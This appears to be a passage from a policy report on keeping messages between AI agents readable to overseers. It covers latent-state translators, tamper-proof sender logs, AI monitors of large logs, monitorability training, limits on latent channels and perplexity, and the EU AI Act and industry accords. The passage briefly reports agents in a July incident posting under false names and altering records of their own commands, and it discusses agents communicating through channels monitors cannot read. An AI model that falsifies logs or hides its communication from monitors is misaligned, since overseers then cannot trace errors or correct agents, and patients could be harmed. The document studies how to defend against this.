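If agents keep using internal states, another model could translate them. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a model to turn unreadable reasoning into text that a monitor can check. A reliable translator could in principle restore all four uses of a message, but existing translations of hidden states often get the general theme right and invent details. In the hospital, a translation might correctly convey that filter use has changed but give the wrong number, and the manager needs to know whether the figure is 20 or 40.

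*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a capable language model with a standard prompt to rate reasoning text on legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it includes). The same scores could help compare translators, but a fluent and complete translation can still be false. Stronger evidence would come from changing one known fact in the sender's input and checking whether the translation changes in the same way. A translator should pass this test on facts not used in its training, and pass it again whenever the developer updates the agents.

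### Records of who sent what

A record of senders, receivers and times is useful even if nobody can read the messages. The hospital can use it to trace the false forecast from one agent to the next and find which agents need correcting. For an investigation, the record should also include what the receiver retrieved, which version of each model was running, and which person approved the result.

Such a record can't show what a message meant, and it is only as reliable as the software that writes it. In July, agents posted under the wrong name and altered records of their own commands. The hospital would therefore need to keep the record where the agents can't change it. It could test the record by choosing finished orders at random and checking whether investigators can trace each one to the messages behind it. Separately, it could send messages under false names and count how many the system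 accepts.

### AI readers of large logs

When there are too many messages for people to read, the obvious remedy is to have AI read them. The monitor doesn't necessarily need to be as capable as the agents it watches. In the study by Baker and colleagues, GPT-4o effectively monitored o3-mini, a more capable model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes tests of whether stronger monitors can get more information from the same text. If they can, developers could improve a monitor without changing the agents.

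AI readers can make mistakes that people don't notice, as the AI analysts did in the July investigation. According to Axios, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

Planted messages can show how many problems a reader finds and how many false alarms it raises. People should also check a random sample of the messages that the reader marked as harmless. If it clears 100,000 messages and people find no problems in a random sample of 300, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared messages are harmful. That could still leave up to about 1,000 harmful messages, so finding rare and serious problems requires a much larger sample or a better way to choose what to check. A second reader from a different developer may catch some of what the first one misses, if their errors differ.

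### Training agents to stay readable

Developers may also be able to restore readability after losing it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) summarizes a study that added a final stage of training. This stage rewards a model when its chain of thought makes its output easier to predict, measured as the mutual information between the two. Because no monitor takes part in the training, the model isn't rewarded for fooling one. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had shortened it. In models without this problem, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses.

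These results are promising for single models, but it is less clear that they would carry over to a group, where the reward would have to concern what the receiving agent does. Rewarding mutual information alone also wouldn't require the agents to write in English. If "F 4 4" always led to a smaller order, it would predict the order perfectly. To show that the method works for a group, researchers would need to find that people could predict the receiver's actions more accurately from the messages and catch more planted errors.

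### Limits on latent channels and on models

A stricter remedy is to limit how much agents can do without text. OpenAI says it did this for looping in Astra, and an industry standard such as Kokotajlo's could set a common limit. To set one, developers would have to know what their agents can do without writing anything. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* calls for tests of what dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought. For a group, testers could give agents the latent channel, take away the text and see which dangerous tasks they can still complete. If the agents fail at those tasks, the limit works. Outsiders would also need enough access to verify that a company keeps to the limit.

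Pachocki has proposed a broader limit. In an essay of November 22, 2026, he asked developers to commit to common limits on their models until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches agreed milestones, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token:

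$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, $L$ was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects that new capabilities could appear when $L$ reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know which ones. He presents this range as an extrapolation, not as the limit itself.

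Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their reasoning, which makes perplexity relevant here. But Pachocki wants to combine several measures, because companies use different data and training after the initial stage can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. A perplexity limit also wouldn't prevent two models within the limit from exchanging KV caches, so it couldn't replace a rule about the channel between agents.

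### The EU AI Act and developers' promises

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Companies that supply or use the system generally must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people detect malfunctions, interpret output correctly, and override or stop the system.

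Neither article mentions messages between agents. The duty to make interpretation possible concerns the system's output, so a company might comply by providing a readable order and explanation, even if its agents exchanged KV caches internally. A regulator could reply that people can't detect a malfunction if they can't find out why the agents halved an order. It is also unclear whether a log must include the content of each message or only record that an agent sent it.

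Many groups of agents may fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients but not routinely ordering supplies, so the hospital's four agents would probably not be covered, even though a shortage of dialysis filters could harm patients.

Developers have come close to promising readability. OpenAI calls preserving the monitorability of chains of thought "a core goal of the research program", but this research goal doesn't extend to what agents send each other. On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. Altman and Brockman called on other companies to join them. Their proposal built on Pachocki's essay, which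 Exame points out announced neither an agreement between companies nor a rule in force.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. It provides for internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes these provisions in detail and mentions no requirement to keep agents' exchanges readable. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could include such a requirement.
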